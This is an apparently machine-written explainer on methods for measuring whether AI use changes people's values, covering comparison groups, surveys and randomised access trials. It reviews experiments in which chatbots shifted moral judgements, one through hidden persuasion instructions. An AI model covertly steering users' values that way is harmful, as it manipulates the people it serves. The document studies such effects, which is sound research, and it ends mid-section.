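# Using Less-Exposed Populations to Detect Changes in Human Values Caused by AI

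## What a less-exposed comparison population can reveal

Many people now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write, study, get advice and talk through personal decisions. If a society's values change as this use spreads, AI may have caused some or none of the change. One way to find out is to follow a comparison population with less exposure to AI. The change in its values serves as an estimate of how the more exposed population's values would have changed without the additional exposure.

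Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace this reasoning to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and describe its modern form as the most common way of estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Researchers have only recently begun to apply it to AI and values. Few studies have measured lasting value change from ordinary AI use, so most of the evidence comes from short chatbot experiments, trials of AI access that measured other outcomes, and older research on television and social media.

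### Value drift, and the part of it that AI causes

Value drift is a change over time, for better or worse, in what a population considers important or right. The *value drift* topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, also includes changes in which people have grown wiser. Whether a particular change is objectionable has to be argued separately.

Populations drift without any help from AI. Views on divorce and same-sex marriage moved a long way in many countries before anyone had a chatbot. AI-induced value drift is the part of value drift that would not have happened without AI:

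AI-induced value drift = (values now, with AI) − (values now, had there been no AI)

Nobody can observe the last term because it is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a condition that did not hold. The difficulty is in estimating it.

The definition has a precedent in work on recommender systems, the software that picks what a social media feed or a shopping site shows. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, considered using people's initial preferences as the baseline and called that proposal "very crude", since people routinely change anyway. They preferred to ask how preferences would have moved without the system's influence, which they approximated in simulation by showing users random content. (A random feed is still a feed, so even this baseline is a stand-in.)

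AI can cause drift in this sense even when people's values don't change. In the simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), each person has an assistant that keeps a running model of that person's values. At each step, the assistant pulls the person toward the stored model by α × (M − V), where V is the person's current value, M is the assistant's record of it and α is the strength of the influence. For example, if a person's score has reached 60, the assistant's record is still 50 and α is 0.1, the assistant pulls the score down by one point. If friends and events push the score up by one point in the same step, it stays at 60. A survey would find no change, but without the assistant the score would be 61. The simulation shows only that this can happen in a model, but that is enough to show that a lack of change doesn't prove a lack of effect.

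### Why before-and-after is not enough

A before-and-after comparison uses the starting point as the counterfactual. As Baker and colleagues point out, this assumes that nothing except the treatment would have changed the outcome. In their example, many US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 2014. In the counties of those states, the average death rate among adults aged 20 to 64 rose from 419.2 to 428.5 per 100,000 between 2013 and 2014. A before-and-after comparison would attribute about nine additional deaths per 100,000 to the expansion. But the rate also rose by 9.1 in states that had not expanded Medicaid, so the two changes differed by about 0.1.

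Values are at least as vulnerable to this problem as death rates. As chatbots spread, there were also elections, wars and price rises, and each year some older people died and some younger ones came of age.

The best-known attempt to find AI-driven change in real usage data has the same problem. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and their users form a feedback loop. The model learns beliefs from people and repeats them with an air of authority. People then grow more confident, in effect counting their own opinions twice, and the next model learns from these more confident people. In the paper's mathematical model, with one AI and N − 1 people, the group settles permanently on a false belief once (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1, where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person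 gives the AI's. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

To look for signs of this outside a model, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free website that gave access to OpenAI's GPT models. Their version held 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They dropped 97,809 that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and had a language model pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

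Their main measure, lineage diversity, asks how far apart two concepts from users' messages tend to lie. A clustering program first arranges all concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the root. For any two concepts there is a smallest branch that contains both. The measure is

D = 1 − log(average of [size of whole tree ÷ size of that branch]) ÷ log(size of whole tree)

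D is 0 if all the concepts are identical, and 1 if random pairs are so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, D is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing both concepts in a pair always has 100 concepts.

Qiu and colleagues then examined the dates when the website switched to a new GPT version. They fitted separate curves to the data before and after each switch and tested whether the slope changed at that point. For the diversity of value-laden concepts, the slope decreased at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. In the abstract, they describe "sudden but sustained drops". Over the whole year, however, value-laden diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. They also followed the heaviest 1% of users individually. The estimated effect of a version switch was negative on all six measures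 but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, with 181 users, it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .07).

The drops could also come from a change in the mix of users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tracked about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot and found that individuals barely changed their habits. The overall trends came mostly from newcomers who behaved differently from the start. Their study measured tasks and writing style, not values, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Qiu and colleagues address this explanation with individual-level regressions, which are the weakest part of their evidence. The regressions are also less reliable than they appear, because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which can change or cover several people.

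The users are also unusual. Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of self-selection bias, but this is hard to reconcile with *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset. It warns that most users probably come from the IT community, that links on particular Reddit forums brought in others, and that anonymity may attract people who want to say toxic things. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that a free site without a login may draw people from countries that ban ChatGPT. Besides making the sample less representative, this recruitment could affect the slope test, which assumes that other influences change smoothly, because a link on a busy forum can suddenly change who uses the site. To explain all the results, such changes would have to happen near three separate switches, which seems unlikely unless the new versions themselves attracted the newcomers.

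Outside events could also have narrowed what people wanted to discuss. A new version of the AI may have been better at some tasks, or more reluctant to discuss some subjects, so that people typed different things without changing their beliefs.

A comparison group would solve some of these problems. Similar people who kept the old version over the same weeks would have lived through the same news, so subtracting their change would remove its effect. Following the same individuals throughout would also rule out newcomers as an explanation. The gap between what people type and what they value would remain. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters chatbot replies for some users.

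### Subtracting the comparison group's change

The basic calculation is called difference-in-differences: the change in the more exposed group minus the change in the less exposed group. Suppose a survey scores some value from 0 to 100, and researchers run it before and after AI use spreads in one group. The exposed group goes from 50 to 56. The comparison group goes from 48 to 51. The estimate is

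(56 − 50) − (51 − 48) = 6 − 3 = 3 points

A before-and-after study of the exposed group would have estimated AI's effect at 6 points, and a single survey of both groups at the end would have found a gap of 5. Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 3 points because it removes both the initial 2-point gap between the groups and the 3-point rise in the comparison group.

The comparison relies on an assumption known as parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed equally if neither had been exposed to AI. The groups may start at different levels, but they must not change in different directions or at different speeds for reasons unrelated to AI. The assumption cannot be tested directly, because we cannot observe how the exposed group would have changed without exposure.

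The true effect of AI is the exposed group's 6-point rise minus the rise that group would have had without AI. The comparison group's 3-point rise is a guess at that second number. The guess may be too low if, for example, the comparison group is older and more rural and its views tend to change more slowly. If the exposed group would have risen 5 points without AI, then AI contributed 1 point. The guess may instead be too high because the comparison group's views naturally change faster. If the exposed group would have risen only 1 point, AI contributed 5, and if it would have risen 6 points anyway, AI contributed nothing.

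Researchers usually check the parallel-trends assumption against earlier surveys. It is more plausible if the two groups moved together for years before AI arrived. But Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, caution that such checks often have too little statistical power to detect a real divergence, and that parallel trends in the past don't guarantee parallel trends later. Reporting a range of possible effects reflects this uncertainty better. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, don't require trends to match exactly, but limit how far the later mismatch may exceed the earlier one. Suppose the estimated effect is 3 points. If the groups had never diverged by more than 2 points over a comparable period, and the later mismatch is no larger, the true effect is between 1 and 5 points, before allowing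 for sampling error. If they had once diverged by 4 points, the range is −1 to 7, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The method also assumes that AI has no effect before the start date, which fails if, say, a school rewrites its lessons because it expects chatbots next year. The choice of scale matters too. Baker and colleagues note that trends can be parallel in one unit and not in another, and value scores have no natural unit. If the comparison group had gone from 20 to 23 instead, it would still have risen by 3 points, and the estimated effect would still be 3. But that is a 15% rise, and the same percentage rise would have taken the exposed group from 50 to 57.5, above the 56 it reached, so the estimated effect in proportional terms would be negative. This is much less of a problem when the groups start close together.

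### Which effect of AI?

A difference between two groups can answer quite different questions, depending on who is in them.

The narrowest effect a comparison can reveal is what using AI does to the person who uses it. To measure it, researchers compare users with non-users in the same society, preferably assigning people to the two groups at random. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), some participants talked with a chatbot that pushed them toward stricter moral judgements, others talked with one that pushed them toward leniency, and a control group provided the baseline. Judgements moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. This is good evidence that a chatbot can shift values, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, in which nobody has told the chatbot to change anyone's mind.

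Comparing users with their non-using neighbours cannot show AI's effect on a society as a whole, because the comparison cancels out whatever AI did to both. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) separates the level of one person and one AI from that of small groups, where users also influence people who never use AI, and from that of whole populations. Roth and colleagues make the general point that the standard set-up assumes one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. To see the effect on a society, researchers have to compare whole regions, communities or periods that differ in how much AI they have, but there are few of these and they also differ in many other ways.

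A developer may also want to know how two models differ in their effects on people's values. Both groups can then use AI, so no unexposed group is needed. Carroll and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove preferences toward a single region, while one focused on immediate engagement did so less. Such a result can help a developer choose between systems, but if both models push values 5 points in the same direction, the comparison will show no difference.

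The Lock-in Hypothesis makes a claim about whole societies, but its strongest test compares a new GPT version with the previous one. Even if every confounder were removed, the drops in diversity would show the effect of the update, not how people's values would have developed without chatbots.

No available group is both untouched by AI and otherwise identical to its users. The candidates fail in different ways:

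| Comparison population | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People whom researchers randomly keep off AI | One person's use | Trials are short, and everyone still lives among AI users |
| Schools, workplaces or regions waiting their turn in a staged rollout | Use by a whole group | The wait is brief, and people may find AI elsewhere |
| Regions with poor or blocked access | A whole society | They also differ in wealth, politics and language |
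| People who choose not to use AI | One person's use | Their values may be the reason they refuse |
| Earlier generations | A whole society | Much besides AI has changed since |
| Communities that keep AI out | A whole society | They are small and unusual |
| Lighter users | One person's use, by amount | They are exposed too, and use less for reasons of their own |
| Users of a different model | One model against another | Effects common to both models disappear |

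## Measuring exposure to AI and change in values

For any comparison population, researchers have to measure each person's AI use and values more than once. Errors in the two measurements can be connected, because people who use chatbots a lot are more likely to use one to fill in the values questionnaire.

### Recording direct exposure

Direct exposure means a person's own use of AI systems, and the dose is the amount of that use, such as hours per week or months since first use. The easiest way to record the dose is to ask people. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults in February 2026, about a quarter said they used chatbots daily, another quarter said they used them several times a week or less, and about half said they did not use them at all.

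Answers like these can identify a comparison population, but they rank users poorly. People misjudge or misremember how often they use technology, as PsyPost notes in *Most people rarely use AI*. The answer options are often coarse too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* asked participants how often they used AI each week, and the highest of the four options was "over 10 times". The average answer was 3.4 out of 4, so the question could hardly separate the heaviest users from the rest. The study also asked how many months participants had been using generative AI (about 26 on average). Account age is a similar measure that doesn't rely on memory, but an account opened in 2023 may have gone unused since then, and some people use chatbots without logging in.

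Usage logs record the time and text of each conversation. Companies have the fullest logs, but researchers often see only samples. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's office software, sampled 105,000 conversations from about a week in February 2026. It excluded educational institutions and data under the company's EU Data Boundary restrictions. Such a sample shows what people use the assistant for, but not how much any one person uses it. Public collections have a similar weakness. Hicke and Tomlinson's filtered copy of a later WildChat release has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled internet addresses, or about 1.4 per address, which is too few to follow most people over time.

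Data donation lets researchers link a person's chat log to that person's survey answers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law, shared them with the researchers and answered a survey. The main limitation is that a donated history covers only one company's product. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues found that 76.5% of their ChatGPT donors also used another AI service more than once a month. People willing to share private conversations may also differ from those who refuse.

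Browser tracking covers several services at once. The study that PsyPost describes drew on more than 14 million website visits and found that AI made up less than 1% of browsing for most people. But a browsing history leaves out phone apps, and a count of visits may not distinguish an hour-long conversation from a quick glance. A browser extension can record the conversations themselves, but it demands more of participants. Potential participants in *Safety Nudges* (2026) answered screening questions about whether they had a computer with Chrome and would keep to one chatbot, either ChatGPT or Claude, for both weeks of the study. Keeping to one chatbot makes the record more complete, but it also restricts the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

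None of these methods deals well with AI inside other products. A search engine may put an AI-written summary above its results, and an office program may offer to draft a reply or summarise a meeting. Someone who reads such text every day can truthfully answer that they never use chatbots. Their browsing history shows a visit to a search page, not whether a summary appeared or whether they read it. Researchers therefore need to ask about these features by name, and to decide in advance whether reading an unrequested summary counts as use. Otherwise some of the supposedly unexposed people will be lightly exposed, and the contrast between the groups will be smaller than it appears. (Random errors in the dose also tend to make AI's effect look smaller than it is.)

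The type of use also matters. An hour spent fixing spreadsheet formulas probably affects someone's values less than an hour spent discussing whether to leave a marriage. Harvard Gazette (2025) describes researchers using a language model to sort nearly a million ChatGPT messages by purpose, such as work, tutoring or personal advice, and checking the results against human classifications. Personal messages rose from half of the total in June 2024 to nearly three-quarters a year later. So two people who use AI for the same number of hours a week, or one person in two different years, may have had quite different exposure.

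### Questionnaires, dilemmas and national surveys

Many psychologists measure values with a theory that Shalom Schwartz developed. It treats values as broad goals that guide people across situations, and it arranges 19 of them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while opposite ones conflict. The circle divides into four groups:

- openness to change, which includes independence and novelty
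- self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power
- conservation, which includes security and tradition
- self-transcendence, which includes care for other people and for the wider world

The first two groups make up a "personal focus" and the last two a "social focus".

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures the values in the current version of the theory. It contains 57 short portraits of people, three for each value. One describes a person who thinks it is important to form their own views. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

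Some people give high ratings to everything, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. Someone with an average of 4 and a self-enhancement score of 4.5 has a centred score of +0.5. If they rate every portrait half a point higher next year, the centred score will still be +0.5, which is right because their priorities have not changed.

Centring creates a different problem. The centred scores sum to roughly zero, so when one rises, others must fall. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured people's values before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Much of the fall in centred self-transcendence, which looks like a loss of concern for others, came from subtracting a higher average. The raw scores dropped by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, while the average rating across all portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26. Studies of value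 drift should report both raw and centred scores.

Moral dilemmas measure something narrower, such as how people weigh rules against results. The raw answers are ambiguous. A person who refuses to kill one stranger to save five may feel strongly about the rule against killing, or may simply care little about the five. The process dissociation method, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced, separates these possibilities with 20 dilemmas. In ten of them, a harmful act leads to the better overall outcome, so rules and results conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it, so both count against the act. If R is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects, then

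outcome-based score U = R(no conflict) − R(conflict)

rule-based score D = R(conflict) ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that involve no conflict and four of the ten that do has U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Someone who always chooses the better outcome has U = 1, so the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu, Kim and colleagues had to exclude participants for this reason in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026).

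Repeated national surveys provide data from before chatbots, which experiments lack. The US General Social Survey began in 1972 and the World Values Survey in 1981, and the European Social Survey has included a short version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire since 2002. These surveys can show whether two groups' values were already diverging before chatbots arrived. However, they mostly sample new people each time, so they track populations rather than individuals. Researchers can use them to compare people by how much they use AI only if the surveys include questions about AI use.

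### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to and whenever they answer. A simple model of one answer is

answer = a + b × value + random error

where a is a starting level and b is how strongly the answer responds to the value. To compare how strongly groups differ or change, researchers need b to be the same in each group and year. To compare average scores, they need a to be the same too.

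AI could change how people answer a survey question without changing the value it is meant to measure. Suppose a survey describes a person who wants to form their own views and asks respondents how much that person is like them. In 2021, a respondent might have pictured someone who resists pressure from friends or newspapers. After two years of asking a chatbot about everything, the same respondent may picture someone who reaches their views without AI. They may then decide that the description fits them less well and choose 4 instead of 5, even though they value independence as much as before.

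Difference-in-differences does not remove this error, because it cancels only those differences between the groups that stay constant over time. Here AI changes the reading partway through, and only in the exposed group, so the estimate of AI's effect includes the error.

The usual check is to fit the model to several portraits of the same value and test whether a and b stay equal across groups and years. This works when answers to one portrait shift relative to the others. If answers to all the portraits shift together, the data look the same as if the value had changed. In that case, researchers can ask people what they took a question to mean, and can also have everyone rate the same fictional character. If users rate an unchanged character as less independent than they did before, their reading of the question has probably changed.

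### How long a measured shift lasts

Three experiments from 2026 measured values or moral judgements after conversations with chatbots. The researchers gave their models very different instructions.

Rahman and colleagues instructed their models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to persuade anyone or recommend a decision. The instructions named no values. The researchers randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. Three groups each discussed a dilemma with a different model (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) for up to ten minutes, and the fourth read a text about it. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old wanted to move out, but a younger sibling at home had a learning disability and depended on them for care. Participants wrote advice about three dilemmas, the first and third without AI and the second after the conversation or reading.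 After each, they completed a different third of the PVQ-RR, so they never saw the same portrait twice.

Between the first and second dilemmas, the people who chatted moved toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who read, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread). Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. After the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The median session took 29 minutes in all, so the shift had faded within minutes.

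The comparison group in this experiment also encountered AI, since it read about 350 words that the same three models had helped to produce, under the same "AI assistant" label. Any effect of reading AI-written text therefore cancels out, and the result measures only the additional effect of conversation. The effect of AI compared with no AI could be larger or smaller. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time for thought may explain part of the shift.

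In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by contrast, the experimenters instructed a model to persuade. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a version of ByteDance's Doubao model, which had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating the other four acts, participants chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. The ratings the model had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of these 47 people had given low ratings to acts they discussed with the model, and those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

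According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings straight after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. The first rating also determined the direction of persuasion, so regression to the mean would push ratings in the same direction as the persuasion, because an unusually high rating tends to be lower next time even if nothing has happened. The experimenters checked for this by splitting the neutral rounds into those with high and low first ratings. These ratings barely moved during the five-minute chats, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral rounds fell as well. The check compared the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, so the size of the lasting effect remains uncertain. The influence was also narrow, in that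 the overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts had disappeared by the follow-up.

Lyu and colleagues took an approach between these two. They programmed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from overall outcomes. They describe this as building in a principle, not as ordering the model to change people's minds. However, defending one principle through 20 dilemmas comes close to persuasion. Their three-wave study recruited 160 people and analysed data from 124. In the first wave, participants answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before answering, and two weeks after that they answered alone again.

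Among people who talked with the rule-based model, the standardised rule-based score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked with the outcome-based model, the outcome-based score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. So about 70% to 80% of each increase remained. At the end, the two groups differed by 0.53 SD on the rule-based score and 0.73 SD on the outcome-based score.

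This is the strongest evidence of the three that a shift can outlast the conversation. The three-wave study shows that two models had different effects, but it doesn't show how either group would have changed without AI, because everyone talked with one. A second experiment, with 274 people, included a group without AI, but it measured moral inclinations only once, during the session. Participants in the three-wave study also answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered the model's arguments.

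A study's findings can depend on when it takes its last measurement. If Rahman and colleagues had stopped after the second dilemma, they would have reported a shift of up to half a standard deviation and missed that it soon disappeared. Even two weeks is a short time for studying values, which usually change over years. A study of value drift needs to take a baseline before exposure rises, then repeat the same measures at intervals over months or years.

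Researchers should also record when each person last used AI. People who talk to a chatbot every day will always have used one recently, so researchers who survey them could mistake a series of temporary shifts for a lasting one. Asking people to answer after a day or two without AI would help distinguish the two. Temporary shifts do not count as drift, but they may still matter in practice because they can occur just as someone is making a decision.

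Asking people whether AI has influenced them is a poor substitute for these measures. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict who shifted. The participants in Hong Kong found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets.

### Survey answers written with AI

If a respondent copies a question into a chatbot and pastes back the reply, the survey data contain the chatbot's answer instead of the person's. The people most exposed to AI are also the most likely to do this, so researchers can mistake the chatbot's answers for a change in people's values caused by AI.

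The most direct figures come from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions these users had made to studies on Prolific, a recruitment platform for researchers. ChatGPT contributed to 1% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably increase between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the users had ChatGPT's help with a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. An increase of one standard deviation in daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds that AI had helped with a given submission. Of the affected submissions, 55% involved subjective matters such as attitudes or preferences, and 53% involved ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers, so removing text boxes from a questionnaire does not keep AI out of the answers.

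Rates of AI use in online surveys vary widely by platform and task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey with several open-ended questions in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, mainly for copying and pasting. Each group had only about 50 people, and pasting does not prove AI use. In Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024), nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI for some of their survey work. Many of them may do so rarely, so the share of submissions involving AI could still be low.

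Programs that complete whole surveys without a person are a separate problem. Westwood (2025) warned about them in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated respondents at rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at or below 1% on the other platforms. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. Westwood objected, in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders cannot examine the tool.

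If AI writes 1% of the exposed group's answers and none of the comparison group's, and its answers score 20 points higher on a 100-point scale than the people's own would have, the estimated effect will be 0.2 points too high. At 10%, the error is 2 points, which could be most of a modest effect. The direction of the error depends on what the chatbot writes. Zulkey reports that AI answers are more neutral and abstract than human ones, and Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that contamination can make extreme attitudes look milder. Heavy users who let AI write their answers could then appear to have become more moderate even if their values hadn't changed.

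Text detectors are a weak defence against AI-assisted survey responses. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors readily caught careless AI use but did little better than chance when an AI imitated a complete respondent. Combining clues from the respondent's behaviour worked better. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pastes, with participants' consent. They also asked one Prolific group not to use AI and flagged nobody in it, but flagged four of the 50 people who weren't asked. The difference could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add.

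Two other safeguards worked less well. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted to using AI, although the researchers suspected that some had. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the answers were then irrelevant or as short as "yes". The risk of not being paid is also little deterrent. Sehgal and colleagues' data include 60 submissions in which people had used AI despite a visible ban and for which a payment decision was recorded, and researchers paid for all of them.

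The safest course for a study of value drift is to collect at least some answers from both heavy and light AI users under supervision, such as in an interview. If the gap between the groups is much smaller under supervision than online, AI-written answers may be part of the reason, though people also answer differently in front of an interviewer. Because a few people produce most of the contamination, Sehgal and colleagues suggest looking for repeated signs of it across a person's submissions. Researchers who follow the same people for years can do this and rerun the comparison without the suspected cases. They should report both results, since dropping those people may also remove many of the heaviest AI users.

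## Randomly giving or withdrawing AI access for individuals

People who use AI heavily differ from people who don't in age, occupation and probably values. If researchers assign access by lottery, the groups with and without access will be alike on average, including in how their values would have changed anyway. Any later difference between them comes from the access or from chance, so researchers don't have to assume parallel trends. Selection bias can return, though, if people ignore their assignment or drop out.

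### Giving access to new users

In the simplest design, researchers recruit people who don't use AI, measure their values, give a random half of them access and survey everyone again later. This estimates the effect of starting to use AI on people who would otherwise have gone without it for the length of the trial. The first survey records people's values before any direct exposure to AI.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect this design to become harder to use as the number of non-users shrinks. Plenty of US adults still don't use chatbots, but many of them probably have reasons for avoiding them. AI may affect these adults differently than it affected people who eagerly took it up in 2023, so results from studying them may not apply to most current users.

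### Encouraging use at random

Researchers often can't control access to AI, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. They can still randomise who is encouraged to use it, for example with a free subscription, a training session or a weekly reminder, and leave everyone free to use it or not.

Suppose they offer 1,000 people a free subscription and offer another 1,000 nothing. A year later, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second use AI regularly, and the groups average 52 and 50 on some value. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they used AI:

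52 − 50 = 2 points

This is the effect of the offer. To get from there to the effect of AI use, note that the offer changed the behaviour of only 40% of people. If it affected values only by getting people to use AI, those 40% must account for the whole difference:

2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 points

The 5 points are the effect on compliers, the people who use AI if encouraged and don't otherwise. The calculation doesn't measure the effect on the 20% who would have used AI anyway, who may be the keenest users, or on the 40% who turned the offer down.

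Comparing users with non-users inside the encouraged group instead would bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed, because people who turn down a free subscription differ from those who accept one. If the users there average 55 and the non-users 47.5, the 7.5-point gap could come partly from those differences.

The complier calculation assumes that the offer changes attitudes only by changing AI use. A training session that presents AI as the future might change the attitudes of people who never log in, and the formula would wrongly attribute that change to AI use. The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't put anyone off using AI. Encouragement designs need many participants because the 5-point effect shows up as a 2-point difference between the groups. Detecting it takes about six times as many people as a trial in which everyone complies.

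### Withdrawing access from existing users

A deactivation experiment estimates what happens when existing users give up AI for a set time. Zhao and colleagues ran one between May and July 2026, randomly assigning 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a comparison, one day. Having the comparison group abstain for a day made the two assignments more alike. The team hoped this would discourage participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted and from quitting when they learned their assignment.

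The study screened 7,900 people on Prolific to find participants. Those who qualified had ChatGPT as their main assistant, had used it at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, and browsed mainly with Chrome. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who rely on it most.

A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI assistant sites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new conversations, so it could detect ChatGPT use on a phone. For other assistants on other devices, the researchers had to rely on what participants told them. Everyone could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys. The 14-day group received another $80 for complying, and the one-day group received another $5.71.

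Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). There was no detectable effect on emotional state, general psychological well-being or time spent working. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

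Two weeks after the abstinence ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This may partly reflect continuing lower use, rather than only a lasting effect of the abstinence, because the 14-day group reported that it was still using AI less. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them also showed lower use in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Dropout is a bigger worry. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group had a larger bonus to wait for. If the extra people who stayed were unusually lonely or sociable, the comparison is biased.

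As a rough worst case, unequal dropout could have shifted the 14-day group's average loneliness score by about 0.25 SD in either direction, more than twice the estimated effect. This figure assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that the surplus finishers, about 13.5% of the group's finishers, were either all the loneliest or all the least lonely. It ignores the baseline survey data on the people who left. When Zhao and colleagues reweighted the finishers to correct for unequal dropout, they got estimates similar to their original ones.

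Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied with their assignment. Dividing the 0.10 SD effect by 0.81 gives about 0.12 SD for people who abstained throughout. This assumes that those who didn't fully comply got no benefit, which is unlikely if they went without AI for most of the two weeks.

The trial did not measure values or political attitudes, so it can't show whether AI has changed what these people care about. Scores on its autonomy questions rose by 0.18 SD at the follow-up, but those questions measure whether people feel free to act as they choose, not how much they value independence. Adding a values questionnaire to such a trial would be easy, but Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, and a two-week effect on values could well be much smaller.

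### Why two weeks may not undo past drift

Three years of using ChatGPT could have changed a person's values. Taking it away for two weeks shows what happens when they stop using it, but not what they would be like if they had never started.

Suppose three years of AI use have raised people's average score on a values measure by 6 points, and 5% of that rise fades during two weeks without AI. In a two-week trial, the average score would fall by 0.3 points among people who stop using AI and rise by about 0.08 points among those who continue, if they keep drifting at the same pace. The trial would find a difference of about 0.38 points, although AI had caused a change of 6. If scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, that difference is about 0.025 SD, and researchers would need roughly 25,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if they use baseline scores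 to reduce noise.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from social media. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned feed. One feed showed posts chosen by an algorithm, and the other showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Some participants had used the algorithmic feed before the trial and some had not, so the experiment tested both switching it on and switching it off.

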